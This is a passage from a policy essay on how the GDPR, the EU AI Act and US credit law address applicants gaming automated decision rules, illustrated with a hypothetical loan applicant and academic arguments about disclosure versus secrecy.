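The GDPR doesn't require anyone to estimate gaming, but two of its general duties come close to doing so. Personal data must be accurate, which rules out the false debt figures that staff entered at the European bank. But if Dana borrows $400 from her brother, her new balance is still accurate. Organisations must also assess the risks to individuals' rights and freedoms before they begin extensive automated evaluation that significantly affects people. An assessor could easily leave out gaming because it mainly threatens the lender, but a careful one would include it, since a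 lender that raises its cutoff to stop gaming may refuse honest applicants who can't afford to adapt.

### Explaining a score without publishing it

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In a second case, which tested how much that includes, an Austrian mobile phone operator had turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, says the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula wouldn't be an intelligible explanation.

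The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but it can also show people how to game the decision. Dana was four points short. Her lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with $400 more in the bank, $800 less card debt or two more years in her job. The first explanation encourages her to borrow the $400 from her brother. The second encourages her to pay off debt, though she could borrow for that too. The third is hard to game, but it is no use to her for two years. A lender that has to explain a refusal can therefore influence how applicants respond by choosing which change to mention, although an explanation that left out the easiest change might not satisfy a court.

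A company can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the company must then show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret, the blog datenschutz notizen reports.

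This procedure was designed for trade secret claims, and a fear of gaming is a different objection. A crude points table, for example, may be very easy to game but worthless to competitors. Bambauer and Zarsky observed in 2018 that European law often weighed transparency against trade secrecy but seldom considered gaming. A lender worried about gaming would probably still have to present its objection as a trade secret claim.

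### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's credit, decide on public benefits or select job applicants. Software that tax authorities use to choose ordinary audits is generally not classed as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, resist trusting the system too much, override its results and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each case, so it permits giving a system autonomy, but oversight should match the system's level of autonomy, its risks and the context.

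An overseer who reads one file at a time would probably miss gaming, but one who looks at all the scores together could notice a cluster of cases just on the favorable side of the threshold, as in Colombia. Article 14 would allow either kind of review.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Dana's lender would have this problem if its system retrained itself only on people it had approved. A fixed rule that applicants gradually learn to game doesn't create a feedback loop in this sense, because the system isn't learning.

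The article also requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a weakness to change their output. This probably doesn't cover Dana, since the lender invited her to apply, the money is really in her account, and the system is working as designed. One of the attacks the article lists, an input designed to make the model err, sounds like her transfer, but it appears in a passage on cybersecurity, next to attacks such as tampering with the training data. Hidden text in a résumé fits the description better, because the applicant put it there to mislead the software. The European bank's loan officers hardly fit it, because entering the data was their job.

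A better argument rests on the article's general duty to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. In the Kenyan team's simulation, a rule that was almost perfect on old data became useless once people responded to it. A provider that had never considered such a response would struggle to show that it had met the duty. On this reading, the Act implicitly requires some estimate of gaming.

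Even then, the duty falls mainly on the company that develops the system. A developer that sells its system to a bank may not know that the bank pays its loan officers a bonus for every loan.

Under the Act, employers and lenders that use high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people must tell those people, but they don't have to publish their rules. Being told may be enough to change how people behave, as it was in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues.

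None of these duties applies to such systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, the GDPR is the main EU law on whether a lender may let its system decide alone.

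### Credit refusals in the United States

American law doesn't generally restrict automated lending decisions, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons. The lender can't just say that the score was too low. Dana's notice might list her short time in her job and her card debt. The lender wouldn't have to tell her how many points each was worth or what would have changed the result, so she wouldn't learn that $400 was enough. This makes the notice less useful than the kind of explanation the European court suggested, both for gaming and for an honest applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off.

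The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires disclosure of up to four main factors that lowered a person's credit score. Bambauer and Zarsky say people can clearly use this information to game the score. But the act also makes gaming harder by letting lenders obtain credit reports without the applicant's consent and by protecting those who supply the data from some lawsuits. Lenders then don't have to rely on what applicants report. This combination seems sensible, since telling people that debt counts against them does little harm if the debt figures come from their creditors.

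The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so the bureau can't remove that duty by withdrawing guidance.

### What bank supervisors ask about models

The three federal agencies that supervise American banks also publish advice on model risk, meaning the losses a bank may suffer because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026, they replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the revision to experience since 2011 and advances in modelling.

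According to the OCC's bulletin, the new guidance covers testing a model, validating it and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. A bank that did this well would eventually notice gaming, though perhaps only after the loans had gone bad. The bulletin doesn't mention borrowers or employees who alter inputs. It says supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

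The guidance doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents, so it would not cover a chatbot that negotiates loan terms. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for comments on banks' use of such systems. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. If Dana's lender were a bank and had chosen its points by rule of thumb, its table would probably not count as a model. The table alone decides who gets a loan, but the guidance defines a model by how the calculation works, not by how much authority the bank gives it.

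A government agency may face a stricter test. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that an agency using a severely gameable system might fail even this lenient standard. That would give the agency a reason to investigate gaming in advance, but a court would consider gaming only after somebody sued. Bambauer and Zarsky propose judging a system by comparing the accuracy of human and automated rules, with the errors from gaming included. This comparison is close to the estimate that the other laws do not require.

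### Does disclosure invite gaming?

Government bodies and companies often say that they must keep their rules secret or people will game them. Tax authorities give this reason for hiding how they choose whom to audit. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if several conditions all hold. The inputs must be loosely tied to what the organisation wants to know, and people must be able to change the inputs that are disclosed. Changing them must also be worth the effort or expense, and must not make the person any more deserving.

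They conclude that an organisation can usually disclose a lot without much risk. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but its software predicts whether the police will arrest the prisoner again for any offence. Revealing this lets the public object that the software predicts the wrong thing, and it gives prisoners nothing to manipulate because they can't change which outcome the software predicts. People can also check their own records for mistakes without learning how the system uses them. Even a list of inputs is fairly safe, in their view, if the weights stay secret.

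Cofone and Strandburg also distrust the motives for secrecy. An organisation with a weak rule has good reason to fear gaming, but it may also want to hide how weak the rule is. Their example is a software company that screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. If it used grades in software engineering courses instead, it could publish the rule and might attract better-qualified applicants. Strandburg told NYU Law that the two had suspected the gaming argument was sometimes "being used as an excuse". *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly argues that worries about gaming and trade secrets can mask self-serving behaviour.

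Bambauer and Zarsky take gaming more seriously but don't conclude that rules should be secret. They argue that privacy law often amounts to a right to game, because it gives people control over how others judge them. A legislature may reasonably accept less accurate decisions in return for that control. They complain that lawmakers seldom admit to making this trade.

They also show that laws can affect gaming without requiring any disclosure. Some American states forbid employers to ask about applicants' criminal convictions. Employers who still want to screen for risk may then turn to inputs that are easier to game than a conviction, which is hard to change. A law can also remove the reason for gaming. After the Affordable Care Act stopped American health insurers from charging sick people more, customers had little to gain by looking healthy, but healthy customers then had to help pay to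 insure the sick.

Theoretical studies in economics reach different conclusions about whether secrecy helps the organisation. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds that, under a broad set of conditions, a firm gains by revealing its algorithm, and that the algorithm's predictions may even improve. In *AI in Action*, Waizmann (2025) finds that when an algorithm learns from customers who adapt to it, the firm does better if customers can't see the inputs. The measurements from Kenya fall between these two findings. Publishing a rule made it less accurate, but the loss was much smaller if the designers had prepared for gaming.

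Cofone and Strandburg make a good case against blanket secrecy, but they are too confident about which inputs are safe. They say Canadian banks can disclose how they assess mortgages because nobody can game income, employment or liquid assets. But Dana's $400 is a liquid asset, and the former Dallas loan officer allegedly falsified borrowers' data to get mortgages approved. Keeping the weights secret doesn't always work either, as Colombia found with its third poverty score. A broker could work out a lender's weights by collecting the explanations that two hundred refused clients received.

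The officials in Colombia and the staff at the European bank could test the rule through their jobs, so they didn't need a disclosure law. Refusing to explain decisions to applicants would not have stopped either group, and would have made it harder for honest applicants to find false entries in their files.
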